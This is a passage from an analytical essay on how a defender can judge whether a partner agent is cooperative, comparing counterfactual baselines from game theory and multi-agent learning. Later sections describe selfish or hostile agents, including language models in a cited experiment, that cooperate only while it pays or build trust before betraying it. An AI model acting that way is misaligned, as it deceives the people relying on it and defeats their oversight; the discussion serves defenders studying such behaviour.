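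Suppose the analyst has only a record of the match and replays the tit-for-tat player's moves from it. Because the partner always cooperated, the tit-for-tat player cooperated in every recorded round. A stand-in facing that recording could defect in every round without punishment and leave the other player with 0, which would raise the partner's score to 7.5. The analyst would be giving the partner credit for not exploiting an opponent that would have retaliated.

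Even a correct policy for the stand-in may not be enough if the other players' reactions would have changed it. In the access game, a defender that recognised a selfish partner might refuse it access. The stand-in would then have no reason to share, the baseline would be 0, and the honest partner would score 9 instead of 13. With the access rule fixed, 4 of the honest partner's 13 points depend on the defender's inability to foresee a theft.

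Fixing the other agents' behavior can also hide a better outcome that the agents could reach only together. In another of Garrido-Merchán's games, two agents choose among three actions and share a single reward. They get 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. A mismatch between the first and second actions gives −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. If one agent always chooses the third action, the other's self-interested reply is to do the same, so choosing it scores 0. Trying the first action instead, in the hope of leading the pair to 10, gives a reward of 0 and a score of −4. The attempt might succeed if the other agent noticed and followed, but a calculation that fixes that agent's behavior leaves this possibility out.

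### Where self-interest already serves the group

In the tit-for-tat example, constant cooperation becomes the best reply if the players are patient enough that each round counts for more than two thirds as much as the one before. At a ratio of 0.7, it earns 10, while alternating earns about 9.8. The stand-in then cooperates in every round, so a partner that does the same scores 0, even though it behaves identically to the partner that scored 2.81.

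The highest score a partner can reach is the best welfare it could bring about, given the others' policies, minus the welfare under the stand-in. When the partner's best policy is also best for the group, this maximum is zero. This is always true in Overcooked, where two cooks earn one shared reward. A selfish cook and one devoted to the team want the same soups delivered, so neither can score above zero, however well they work together.

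Such a zero score should not make a defender distrust the partner, which may be safe as long as their interests coincide. But, as with compliance with shallow treaties, the partner's behaviour does not show what it would do if those interests diverged.

Willis and colleagues measure how far apart the two interests are in a given game. They let each agent keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others, who do the same. With n agents, agent i ends up with:

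s × (its own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards)

At s = 1 each agent is selfish, and at s = 1/n everyone's reward counts equally, so each agent does best by maximising the total. The self-interest level of the game is the largest s at which all agents still prefer to cooperate. A level near 1 means agents need hardly any stake in one another's success to cooperate, while a level near 1/n means they need to care about others almost as much as about themselves.

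For games too complex to solve exactly, Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training. They first train agents to be selfish, then lower s in steps until the total reward is statistically no worse than the best they observe. Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding because they have to unlearn their habits. In Commons Harvest, the average total reward was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, which puts the level between those values. An agent therefore has to value another's apple at between a third and two fifths of its own. These estimates rest on five training runs and a handful of values of s. The "cooperative" agents in Commons Harvest also collected fewer apples in total than a single agent did alone, so the best total observed is well short of the best possible.

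The self-interest level for a second game, Clean Up, lies between 0.25 and 0.29. Seven agents again pick apples, but the apples grow only if agents keep a river clean. Even selfish agents clean, because cleaning lets them harvest apples. In one recording, three of them cleaned at the start, left to harvest when apples appeared, and came back only when pollution had stopped the growth. Agents trained at the self-interest level typically started cleaning earlier. Counting any cleaning as cooperation would give selfish agents credit for work they did for themselves. A comparison with the stand-in avoids this by counting only the effect of what a partner did beyond that work.

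The same calculation applies to the access game, where only the partner makes choices. If the partner keeps a share s of its own payoff and receives a share 1 − s of the defender's, it gets 9 − 12s from honesty and 8s − 4 from theft. Honesty gives it more when s is below 0.65, so a partner with more than a 35 percent stake in the defender's payoff would choose to be honest.

The score and the self-interest level can give opposite indications of danger because the score measures how much welfare is at risk from selfishness, while the level measures how much the partner's incentives would have to change to remove that risk. If a theft reduced the defender's payoff by 100, the honest partner's score would rise from 13 to 103, which suggests a much wider gap between selfish and honest conduct. The self-interest level would also rise, to 0.75, which means that a smaller stake in the defender's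 payoff would be enough to keep the partner honest, because theft would do more damage.

An analyst may also misjudge which actions serve an agent's self-interest. Willis and colleagues tried a third game, Externality Mushrooms, in which five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. They found that eating green mushrooms is the best strategy even for a purely selfish agent. A red mushroom gives 1 to whoever eats it, and a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents, so eating red looks like the selfish choice. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later when the others eat green ones too.

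The researchers trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning algorithm. When all five agents trained together from the start, they did not discover this benefit, which came many steps after the choice that produced it. They settled on eating red mushrooms almost exclusively, which left them worse off. Agents learned to eat green ones only if the researchers started with one agent and added the others gradually, because each agent's share of a green mushroom is larger in a small group. An analyst who used one of the red-eating agents as the stand-in would give a positive score to a partner that ate green mushrooms purely for its own benefit.

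## Choosing what to compare the partner with

Compared with the self-interested stand-in, the withholder in the access game earned 4 points for sharing nothing. A defender that only wanted to be left alone may find this fair, but one that had paid for the partner's data would not. A partner scores zero if it matches the comparison policy's result, and it gets credit for doing better or blame for doing worse, so the choice of policy implies a view of what the partner owed.

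If a lifeguard and a tourist who cannot swim both watch a swimmer drown, each scores zero compared with doing nothing. Compared with the best each could have done, the lifeguard scores much worse, because the lifeguard could have saved the swimmer and the tourist could have done very little. Most people would hold the lifeguard to this higher standard because lifeguards take on a duty to rescue, and a partner that signs a contract to share threat data takes on a similar duty.

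### Doing nothing

The simplest alternative to the self-interested stand-in is a policy of inaction:

Score = W(p, o) − W(0, o)

Here 0 stands for doing nothing, p for the partner's policy, and o for everyone else's policies. In the access game, the withholder's policy is to do nothing, so the scores are the defender's payoffs, from 9 for the honest partner to −14 for the saboteur. This comparison suits a stranger, who has no duty to help the defender but should not harm it.

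Researchers who train teams of AI agents use the same subtraction for another purpose. When the whole team receives a single reward, an agent cannot tell how much it contributed. "Difference rewards" address this by giving each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. In the version that Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, describe, the agent stays in the game but takes a default action c:

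Difference reward = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ₐ, cₐ))

Here, s is the state, u is the combination of all the agents' actions, and u₋ₐ is that combination without agent a's action. Agent a cannot influence the second term, so it can raise its difference reward only by raising the team's reward.

Comparing a partner with its absence can give a different result from comparing it with standing still. In a narrow kitchen, an idle cook blocks the way to the stove, so if standing still is the default, a cook gets credit merely for stepping aside. Inaction can also be harmful when others depend on the partner. A contractor that stops maintaining the defender's backups may do as much harm as an attacker would, yet it would score zero if inaction is the default.

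Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that the default action can be difficult to choose, and researchers are still working on the problem. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) addresses it for tasks with continuous actions.

Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, needs no default action. It compares the value of an agent's action with the average value of all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by the probability that its policy gives each one. A "critic", a learned estimate of the team's future reward, provides these values, with the other agents' actions held fixed. The researchers tested COMA on combat in the video game StarCraft, with each unit seeing only part of the battlefield. It performed significantly better on average than other methods of the same kind.

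COMA's baseline would be a poor choice for judging an adversary because it compares an agent with its own habits. A partner that always steals always matches its own average, so it scores zero. Suppose that, when given access, a habitual thief steals nine times in ten and otherwise shares, while a mostly honest partner shares nine times in ten and otherwise steals. In round 3, the defender gets −8.7 on average from the thief and 1.7 from the mostly honest partner. The defender gets 3 when either partner shares, so the thief scores 3 + 8.7 = 11.7 for sharing, while the mostly honest partner scores only 3 − 1.7 = 1.3.

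This is not a flaw in COMA, which Foerster and colleagues designed to train agents that share a goal. But according to *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space*, how accurately the baseline measures an agent's contribution depends on the agent having tried each action often enough in each state during training. A partner that has never attacked gives the defender no data on how much damage an attack would do.

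### The most the partner could have given

A stricter defender can compare the partner with the policy that would have been best for welfare:

Score = W(p, o) − highest W the partner could have brought about

This score is never positive. If welfare is the defender's payoff, the best case in the access game is 9, so the honest partner scores 0, the thief −13, the saboteur −23 and the withholder −9. The comparison makes sense when the partner has promised its full effort or has been paid for it. Otherwise, it sets no limit on how much the partner is expected to sacrifice. The withholder would score −9 even if sharing data would have lowered its own payoff by 1,000, and a partner that did more than it had to could still not score above 0.

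Lerer and Peysakhovich use a cooperative policy as the standard in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), but they count what the partner gains by departing from it. Their agent, amTFT, is the forward-looking method that did better in the risky version of Pong. It adapts tit-for-tat to games in which cooperation takes a whole sequence of choices and no single move carries the label "defect". After each of the partner's moves, it computes a debit:

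Debit = partner's expected payoff after its actual move − its expected payoff after the cooperative move

Both expectations assume that the players cooperate from then on. The agent cooperates until the total debit passes a threshold, then defects for k turns and returns to cooperation. The agent chooses k so that the partner loses more from the missed cooperation than it gained by defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier tit-for-tat example, one defection gains the partner 2 (5 instead of 3). The partner then loses 2 in each turn of mutual defection (1 instead of 3). One turn would only cancel the gain, so the agent has to defect for two.

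Because the debit depends on payoffs, a partner can cooperate in its own way without penalty as long as the results are equivalent. In the access game, however, the debit gives a strange ranking. Sharing three times would have left the partner with −3. The thief ends with 4, so its debit is 7. The withholder's debit is 3, and the saboteur's is only 1, because its only gain was avoiding the cost of the last report. A threshold of 2 would flag the withholder but not the saboteur. The debit is meant to make cheating unprofitable, and it does not detect a partner that does great damage for little or no gain.

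A 2025 proposal measures the other agent's loss instead, but sets a much lower standard. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, want AI assistants to work well with people over long periods without knowing their preferences in advance. They define an agent's altruistic regret as follows:

Altruistic regret = Σ (other agent's payoff in the reference equilibrium − its actual payoff)

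The sum runs over all the steps of the game. The analyst finds the reference equilibrium by listing the Nash equilibria, removing any that are worse for both agents than another equilibrium, and choosing the remaining one that gives the other agent the lowest payoff.

Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers boxing. Each gets 2 if they meet at their preferred event, 1 if they meet at the other, and nothing if they go separately. An opera lover who always insists on the opera has no altruistic regret, because the boxing fan still gets 1, the same as in the boxing fan's worse equilibrium. The regret is positive only if they fail to meet. This is a reasonable standard for agents that mainly need to coordinate.

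The standard is too weak when agents are tempted to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so two agents that always defect have no altruistic regret. In the access game, the defender makes no choices, so the only equilibrium is for the partner to share twice and steal. Each partner's altruistic regret is then the negative of its score against the self-interested stand-in.

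### A fair share

A defender may expect more from a partner than inaction and less than complete devotion. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, uses a midpoint between generous and selfish behaviour as the reference. He wanted to explain why people give up money to help those who are kind to them and to punish those who are unkind. His measure of kindness is:

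Kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) ÷ (highest possible payoff − worst possible payoff)

All of these are payoffs to the recipient, who is the defender in the access game. The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest payoff the partner could have given and the lowest it could have given in an efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-efficient, if no other available outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

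The partner can give the defender at most 9. The lowest efficient outcome is theft, which leaves the defender with −4. Destruction leaves the defender with −14, but it is inefficient because both sides would have done better if the partner had withheld throughout. The equitable payoff is therefore the average of 9 and −4, which is 2.5. The full range includes destruction, so it is 9 + 14 = 23. The honest partner's kindness is (9 − 2.5) ÷ 23, or about 0.28.

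| Partner | Against inaction | Against the defender's best case | Debit | Rabin's kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest partner | 9 | 0 | 0 | +0.28 |
| Thief | −4 | −13 | 7 | −0.28 |
| Saboteur | −14 | −23 | 1 | −0.72 |
| Withholder | 0 | −9 | 3 | −0.11 |

The withholder behaves the same way in every column, but its rating changes. It is neutral compared with inaction, deficient compared with the best case, and slightly unkind by Rabin's measure, whereas its score was positive when compared with the self-interested stand-in.

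The ranking, however, is the same in every column except the debit: honest partner, withholder, thief, saboteur. Each of those columns subtracts a constant from the defender's payoff, and Rabin's also divides by a constant. A defender choosing the best of several partners in the same situation therefore doesn't have to decide what they owed. It does have to decide this if it trusts every partner that scores above zero, or if it compares partners in different situations, where the constants differ.

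Rabin's measure is most useful for predicting whether somebody will feel well treated and respond in kind. He calls it "purposely simplistic" and shows that his results hold for other rules that place the equitable payoff among the efficient outcomes. But the choice of rule can still determine whether a particular act counts as kind. If the midpoint were calculated with the worst outcome of all as its lower end, it would be −2.5, and the withholder's kindness would change from −0.11 to +0.11.

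The midpoint also depends on what the partner could have done, even if it was unlikely to do it. As with the self-interested stand-in, the withholder scores higher when theft would do more damage, and its kindness becomes positive once the loss from theft exceeds 15. A partner could therefore seem kinder by acquiring a more damaging way to profit at the defender's expense, even if it still shared nothing. Kindness scores also don't reflect the size of the stakes, since multiplying all the payoffs by a million leaves every score unchanged.

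But looking at unchosen options has the advantage of showing whether the partner had a choice. Rabin describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player can only cooperate. That player's kindness is zero, so the other player has no reason to reciprocate. Similarly, a partner shows no goodwill by sending threat reports if its software sends them automatically and the partner can't turn this off.

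### Gaining at the group's expense

Another approach is to define what counts as a breach and treat a partner as cooperative if it avoids one. Turner's essay *What counts as defection?* (2020) starts from the informal idea that a player defects by increasing its own payoff at the expense of the group. To make this precise, Turner needs a strategy profile, meaning a policy for every player, and a set of weights wⱼ, none of them negative, which say how much each player's payoff counts. An action is a defection against the profile if it meets two conditions:

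1. Personal gain: the player gets more than it would by following the profile.
2. Social loss: the weighted total Σ wⱼuⱼ is lower than it would be under the profile.

Cooperation then means keeping to a profile despite an opportunity to defect. The profile serves as the comparison policy, and here too, changing it can change whether the partner counts as cooperative.

In the access game, with each partner's whole plan treated as one action and both sides weighted equally, the result depends on the profile. If the profile is honest sharing, the thief, the saboteur and the withholder all defect, because each gets more than the −3 it would get by sharing honestly and each reduces the total. If the profile is withholding, none of them defects. The thief gains 4, but the total stays at 0. The saboteur lowers the total by 16 but loses 2 itself, so it fails the first condition. An agent that accepts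 a loss relative to the profile in order to hurt others never defects in this sense, however much damage it does. If the profile is the thief's own plan, no plan counts as a defection, because no other plan gives the partner more.

Turner proves that defection is impossible in any constant-sum game if all players have equal weight. The payoffs in such a game always add up to the same number, so the second condition, which requires the total to change, is never met. Defection is possible in prisoner's dilemmas, but not in games where all players receive the same payoff, since nobody can gain at the expense of the rest.

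Many models of attack and defence are zero-sum, meaning the payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose an attacker steals something worth 10 to both sides. The attacker gains 10 and the defender loses 10, so if both payoffs are weighted equally, the theft doesn't count as defection. The same problem affects every counterfactual measure that defines welfare as the sum of payoffs. If all outcomes have the same sum, the partner scores zero against any comparison policy, whether the partner guards the server or steals everything on it.

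The defender can give its own payoff more weight. With a weight of 2 for the defender and 1 for the attacker, the same theft changes the weighted total by 10 − 20 = −10 and so counts as a defection. Turner allows this, and suggests that the weights might reflect a perceived social agreement or the result of bargaining. The weights then have to incorporate the judgement that the attacker has less claim to the goods than their owner, because the payoffs do not.

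Using the defender's payoff alone also works, and so does Rabin's kindness, which measures only what the other side receives. In a zero-sum game, however, a partner can help the defender only by hurting itself by the same amount, so cooperativeness means willingness to lose. The model must include gains that both sides can share in order to represent a partner the defender could profitably deal with. It should also allow for attacks that destroy value, such as theft in the access game, where the thief gains 6 and the defender loses 10.

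### Two attackers and one loss

Suppose that two partners have access to the same server and both destroy it, so the defender loses 20. If either had held back, the other would still have destroyed the server, a situation that philosophers and lawyers call overdetermination. Each partner therefore scores zero compared with inaction. Each also scores zero compared with any other policy, because the loss is the same whatever one partner does while the other's policy stays fixed. Rabin's kindness is also zero, by definition, when an agent cannot affect the other side's payoff.

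The error reverses if the attack requires both partners, for example because each holds half of a password. Each attacker could then have prevented the whole loss, so each scores −20 and the scores add up to twice the damage.

The Shapley value, named after the same Shapley who introduced stochastic games, avoids both errors. The analyst imagines the agents joining one at a time, notes how much each changes the result when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. For agent i among n agents, the formula is:

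Share of i = Σ [|J|! × (n − |J| − 1)! ÷ n!] × (v(J with i) − v(J))

The sum covers every group J that does not include i. The value v(J) is what the group brings about by itself, and |J| is the number of agents in it. The fraction in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of J arrive before i.

Two attackers can arrive in two orders. If either can destroy the server alone, the first to arrive does all the damage, so each averages −10. If the attack requires both, the second to arrive completes it, and each again averages −10. In both cases, the shares add up to the actual loss. But the defender can't tell from the shares which attacker is dangerous alone, so it has to look at the values of the separate groups.

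Mu and Najib (2026) adapt this idea to stochastic games in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They first test whether an agent is responsible at all. An agent is responsible if some group's strategies guarantee the outcome when combined with the agent's own strategy, but not without it. Each of the two server attackers passes this test with an empty group, because its own strategy guarantees the loss.

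Mu and Najib measure each agent's responsibility with the Shapley value. They define v(J) as the probability of the bad outcome when the members of group J keep to their strategies and everyone else does whatever makes that outcome least likely. For the server, v(J) is 1 if J includes at least one attacker and 0 otherwise, so each attacker's responsibility is one half.

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. The best each can do is brake, but braking fails to stop car A with probability 0.2 and car B with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash. If only B had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.6, and if only A had braked, it would have been 0.2. If both had braked, it would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A's responsibility is the average amount by which its braking would have reduced the probability of a crash, with B braking (0.6 −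 0.12) and without (1 − 0.2), which is 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.24 for B. A bears more responsibility because it could have stopped more reliably. The two figures add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the probability that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked.

An analyst who uses the Shapley value still needs a comparison policy to specify what the agents outside a group would do. In the access game, the analyst could assume that nothing happens unless both sides take part. With summed payoffs, each side would then get half the total, so the defender would receive 8 of the 16 points of blame for the saboteur's attack. Under Mu and Najib's assumption, the saboteur would bear full responsibility for the defender's loss, because only the saboteur's choices could have prevented that loss.

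The result also depends on who counts as a separate agent. If three accounts each destroy the server, each receives a third of the blame. If one person controls two of them, that person receives two thirds in total, but would receive only half if the calculation counted people instead of accounts. The calculation becomes laborious as the number of agents grows, because each additional agent doubles the number of groups, which exceeds a million with 20 agents.

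### What people compare with

Experiments on bargaining suggest that people, like Rabin's measure, take unchosen options into account. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A purely self-interested player would accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers they find unfair. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003) that how often people rejected the same offer depended on which alternative the proposer had passed up, so payoffs alone cannot explain the rejections.

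Wu and colleagues tested how much judgements of responsibility depend on an agent's intention and how much on the difference the agent made to the outcome. Participants watched animations in which a red figure tries to reach a star before time runs out. A blue figure, which can move boxes, wants either to help or to hinder the red one.

The first experiment had 200 participants in four groups of 50, and every group saw the same 30 animations. One group judged what blue intended, another whether red would have succeeded without blue, and a third how much effort blue made. The fourth rated how responsible blue was for the result. The researchers then predicted the responsibility ratings from the other groups' answers. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.90 using intention alone, 0.68 using whether blue made a difference, and 0.93 using both. When blue deliberately blocked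 red's path, people held it less responsible if red would have failed anyway, so they too partly excuse an attacker whose attack made no difference.

In the second experiment, with 150 new participants and 24 animations, blue could also pretend to help. In one scene, it lifts a box as if to clear the way but leaves it where it was, so red has to backtrack and fails to reach the star. The difference blue made now predicted responsibility slightly better than its intention did, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.83, and the two together reached 0.92. Individuals varied more than before, and the combined model gave the best fit for only 14 of the 50 people who rated responsibility, compared with 30 of 50 in the first experiment. Wu and colleagues suggest that people were less certain about both factors and therefore differed in which one they relied on.

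These results support using both intention and a counterfactual, but they are little evidence of which counterfactual people prefer. The researchers asked only what would have happened without blue, and they note that people might instead imagine a reasonable person, or themselves, in blue's place. The animations also cannot separate inaction from self-interest. Blue has no goal apart from helping or hindering, so a selfish blue would have no reason to act.

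In the third experiment, 100 people judged red as well as blue. Half saw two rounds between the same pair, and the other half saw only the second, in which red always failed. Blue took the same actions in both rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had seen the earlier round held red more responsible for its failure (72.7 compared with 44.0), because red should have learned what to expect from blue. They also held blue less responsible (49.9 compared with 59.5).

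A defender can expect similar blame if it gives access to a partner that has already robbed it. But blue behaved no better in front of the people who had seen both rounds, so its lower rating is not a reason to trust it more.

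## When the partner cooperates first and attacks later

A selfish or hostile partner may behave well for a long time because doing so earns it an opportunity to attack. In the access game, the thief gives up 2 in the first two rounds for the chance to steal 6 in the third. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the same sequence in economic models of reputation, where a player typically builds trust before exploiting it, and the exploitation destroys the trust.

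German counter-intelligence tried this during the Second World War. It captured radio transmitters belonging to the Red Orchestra, the main Soviet spy network in Western Europe, and used them to keep sending messages to Moscow, some of them accurate and important. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) suppose that the Germans wanted to preserve Moscow's trust until a lie would do the most harm. The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, was only pretending to cooperate with the Gestapo and managed to warn Moscow.

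### Spending a reputation

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other agent cannot prove that it is reliable just by saying so. It must provide accurate information or useful service over time. Even an enemy therefore has reason to build a good reputation, and Sobel works out when it is in the enemy's interest to exploit that reputation.

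Ettinger and Jehiel use a game of this kind, and a version with only two messages shows how it works. In each round, the true state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender knows the state and reports it, truthfully or not. The receiver then chooses a number between 0 and 1 and loses the squared distance between that number and the true state, multiplied by the round's weight. A friendly sender always tells the truth, while an enemy sender gains whatever the receiver loses.

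The receiver does best to choose a number whose distance d from the message equals the probability that the message is false. In a round of weight w, the enemy therefore gets w × d² by telling the truth and w × (1 − d)² by lying. The receiver learns the true state after each round, so a single lie exposes the enemy. From then on the receiver ignores the messages and chooses ½, which gives the enemy w/4 per round.

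Suppose three quarters of senders are friends, and the first message has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 5. In equilibrium, every enemy tells the truth first and lies second. The receiver fully believes the first message and gives the second a one-quarter chance of being false. An enemy gets 0 + 5 × (¾)² = 2.81 this way, compared with 1 + 5/4 = 2.25 if it lies at once. After the true first message, the receiver still puts the probability that the sender is a friend at 0.75.

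If the second message has a weight of only 2, always waiting would give the enemy 1.13 and lying at once would give it 1.5. In equilibrium, about a third of enemies therefore lie at once, so a true first message raises the probability that the partner is a friend to about 0.82. A true first message is weaker evidence of a friend when the second message counts for more, because more enemies wait. All of them wait once the second message counts at least 3.2 times as much as the first.

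Ettinger and Jehiel tested a longer version with twenty messages, in which the fifth counted five times as much as any other. Machines that always told the truth made up 20 percent of the senders, and people with the enemy's payoffs made up the rest. In the main version, the human senders had to lie in about half of their messages but could choose which ones, and the receivers knew this rate.

About 27 percent of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round, a larger share than in equilibrium. After four true messages, a receiver was slightly more likely to be facing one of these senders than a machine, and a receiver who understood this would have distrusted the fifth message. But the receivers trusted it too much, and the senders who used this tactic earned more than the others.

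Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that many receivers applied the overall rate of lying to every round. If people lied half the time in every round, only one in sixteen would tell the truth four times in a row. By that reasoning, four true messages raise the probability that the sender is a machine from 20 to 80 percent, and the chance of a lie in the fifth round is only 10 percent. In the version published in 2021, they report that most receivers showed no caution in the key round if they had not yet caught a lie. The results fit a model in which three quarters of the participants reason in this coarse way.

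### Cooperating until near the end

Sobel's enemy wants to do harm, but a partner that is merely selfish can also appear cooperative for a long time. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a > 1 and the other gets b < 0.

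If both players are selfish and both know it, they defect throughout. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change what happens in the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Yet people in experiments on this game commonly cooperate for a while.

Kreps and colleagues explain this with a small doubt. One player, here the defender, thinks there is a probability q that the partner can play only tit-for-tat. Their argument, slightly condensed, has four steps:

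1. Once it is common knowledge that the partner is selfish, both sides defect for the rest of the game and get 0.
2. If n rounds remain and the defender cooperated in the last one, it can expect at least qn + b. It can cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good, which earns n against tit-for-tat and at worst b against a selfish partner.
3. A selfish partner that imitates tit-for-tat ends up within a − b of the defender's payoff. It can therefore expect at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a, even if the defender has just defected.
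4. Defecting on a cooperative defender gives the partner at most a, and then nothing. Imitating tit-for-tat is better as long as more than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds remain.

With a = 1.5, b = −1 and q = 0.1, that limit is 72. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a selfish partner therefore plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 928. If the defender gives tit-for-tat only a 1 percent chance, the limit is 702, and the imitation still lasts at least 298 rounds. Kreps and colleagues say these limits are loose, so the imitation may last longer. Throughout the imitation, the defender, in their words, "infers nothing from the observed behavior" of the partner.

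Cooperation may continue even if the defender knows that the partner is selfish. As long as the partner isn't sure that the defender knows, the defender does better to act as if it were deceived. But cooperation also depends on what kind of good partner the defender thinks it might face. If the only doubt is whether the partner enjoys mutual cooperation, and everyone knows that the defender doesn't, both sides defect from the start.

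Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well. Ettinger and Jehiel's participants followed the equilibrium less closely, but their game gave senders a different motive. The selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma profits from cooperation and would be glad to continue it, whereas the enemy in the messaging game gains only from betrayal. Both look the same in the early rounds, but the selfish player is fairly safe to cooperate with while many rounds remain, and the enemy may attack as soon as the stakes are high enough.

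### What the defender should believe

Security researchers have built the same uncertainty into models of intrusion. In Huang and Zhu's dynamic games, a network user may be legitimate or an attacker in disguise. The defender updates its belief about the user after observing each stage and chooses its precautions accordingly, while the attacker takes those beliefs into account. In Bils and colleagues' model, the target knows who its adversary is but not whether that adversary has a secret source of information. An adversary with such a source leaves the information unused for a time to seem ignorant, so the target acts more openly.

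A defender revises its belief with Bayes' rule, multiplying each type's prior probability by the probability that this type would have behaved as observed, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the defender gives the honest partner a probability of 0.5, the thief 0.2, the saboteur 0.1 and the withholder 0.2 before the access game starts. The first act of sharing rules out the withholder and raises the other three probabilities to 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The honest partner is still two and a half times as likely as the thief, because both were certain to share. The second act of sharing changes nothing. If the defender had considered only the three types that share, neither round would have changed its belief.

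Whether access is worth granting therefore depends on what the defender believed beforehand. Suppose a thief is the only alternative to an honest partner, and p is the probability of honesty. In round 3, access brings the defender 3 from an honest partner and costs it 10 with a thief, while refusing access gives 0. Access pays if:

3p − 10(1 − p) ≥ 0, or p ≥ 10/13

This is about 0.77. If the alternative is a saboteur, which costs the defender 20, the threshold rises to 20/23, or about 0.87.

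The threshold is lower at the start of the game, because even a thief delivers 6 before it steals. Over all three rounds, automatic access benefits the defender on average if 9p − 4(1 − p) is positive, which is true when p exceeds 4/13, or about 0.31. When p is between 0.31 and 0.77, the defender gains by promising access but would prefer to break the promise in round 3.

Suppose the defender can refuse to admit a partner, half of all partners are honest and the rest are thieves, and honest partners always share. If the defender admitted every partner that shared, all the thieves would share and the defender would lose 3.5 on average in round 3. If it always refused, no thief would share, but then every partner that shared would be honest and worth admitting. In equilibrium, the defender admits a third of the partners that share. A thief that shares then expects to gain 6 × ⅓ = 2, exactly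 what it loses by sharing, and 30 percent of thieves share.

Sharing is now evidence of honesty, since it raises the probability that the partner is honest from 0.5 to 10/13. But the defender has to turn away two thirds of the honest partners as well, because if it admitted them all, thieves would have reason to imitate them again.

### How far ahead to look

In the earlier calculation, two acts of sharing earn 6 points when the score covers only two rounds. They earn none when it also covers the theft in round 3, because the self-interested stand-in would then share too. This zero is not evidence of good will or of malice, because the honest partner gets the same score. A defender that started out 90 percent sure of its partner should therefore still be 90 percent sure after two rounds.

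In an experiment from Malenfant's *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), a language model could either keep a small reward or give it up to uncover a hidden danger to another agent. Malenfant varied how much the model had to give up and its share of the team's reward. When helping slightly raised the model's own payoff, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 helped every time. When helping slightly lowered it, GPT-5.6 Sol never helped. Fable 5 helped in 97.9 percent of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff. A defender that had watched only the cases where helping was profitable would have seen almost no difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.

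The defender rarely knows when an attack would come, but it can set the horizon by working out how long a selfish agent could wait and still gain from attacking. If each act of sharing lowers a thief's payoff by 1 and the theft raises it by 6, the thief will share up to five times to get access, but it ends up worse off if it has to share seven times. Looking further ahead adds nothing unless a more valuable target becomes available. If the theft were worth 60, the thief would share up to 59 times.

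This limit depends on the partner losing something by behaving well. A contractor that earns a fee for every month of honest work can wait forever, so no length of service rules out a planned theft. The limit also doesn't apply to the saboteur, which accepts a material loss and may think the damage worth any number of reports. To find a limit for the saboteur, the defender would have to know how much it values the damage.

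The partner may also doubt that it will still be there when the opportunity comes. Let c be the probability, after each round, that the relationship continues to the next. When the game begins, the thief's plan is worth:

−1 − c + 6c²

This is positive only if c is above one half. At c = 0.4 it is −0.44, so the stand-in would not start sharing. A partner that does start earns credit, because it has shown something other than a wish to steal. Once a partner has shared, it has already taken the loss from doing so. Sharing again and then stealing is worth −1 + 6c, or 1.4, so even a selfish agent that had already shared once would share again, and the second act of sharing earns no credit.

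If the defender does not know whether round 3 will offer anything to steal, it can weight the two scores by their probabilities. If there is a 70 percent chance of an opportunity that the partner foresees, the two acts of sharing earn 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points. The defender should also keep the two original scores, because 1.8 can look like mild good will when it mostly reflects the defender's own uncertainty.

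A defender determined to distrust a partner can explain any cooperation as preparation for a sufficiently distant attack, so a very long horizon is not always the cautious choice. The defender should have to state what the partner could gain by attacking, when it could gain it, and what it would lose by waiting. If no plausible attack would make up for that loss, the defender should give the partner credit for its early cooperation.

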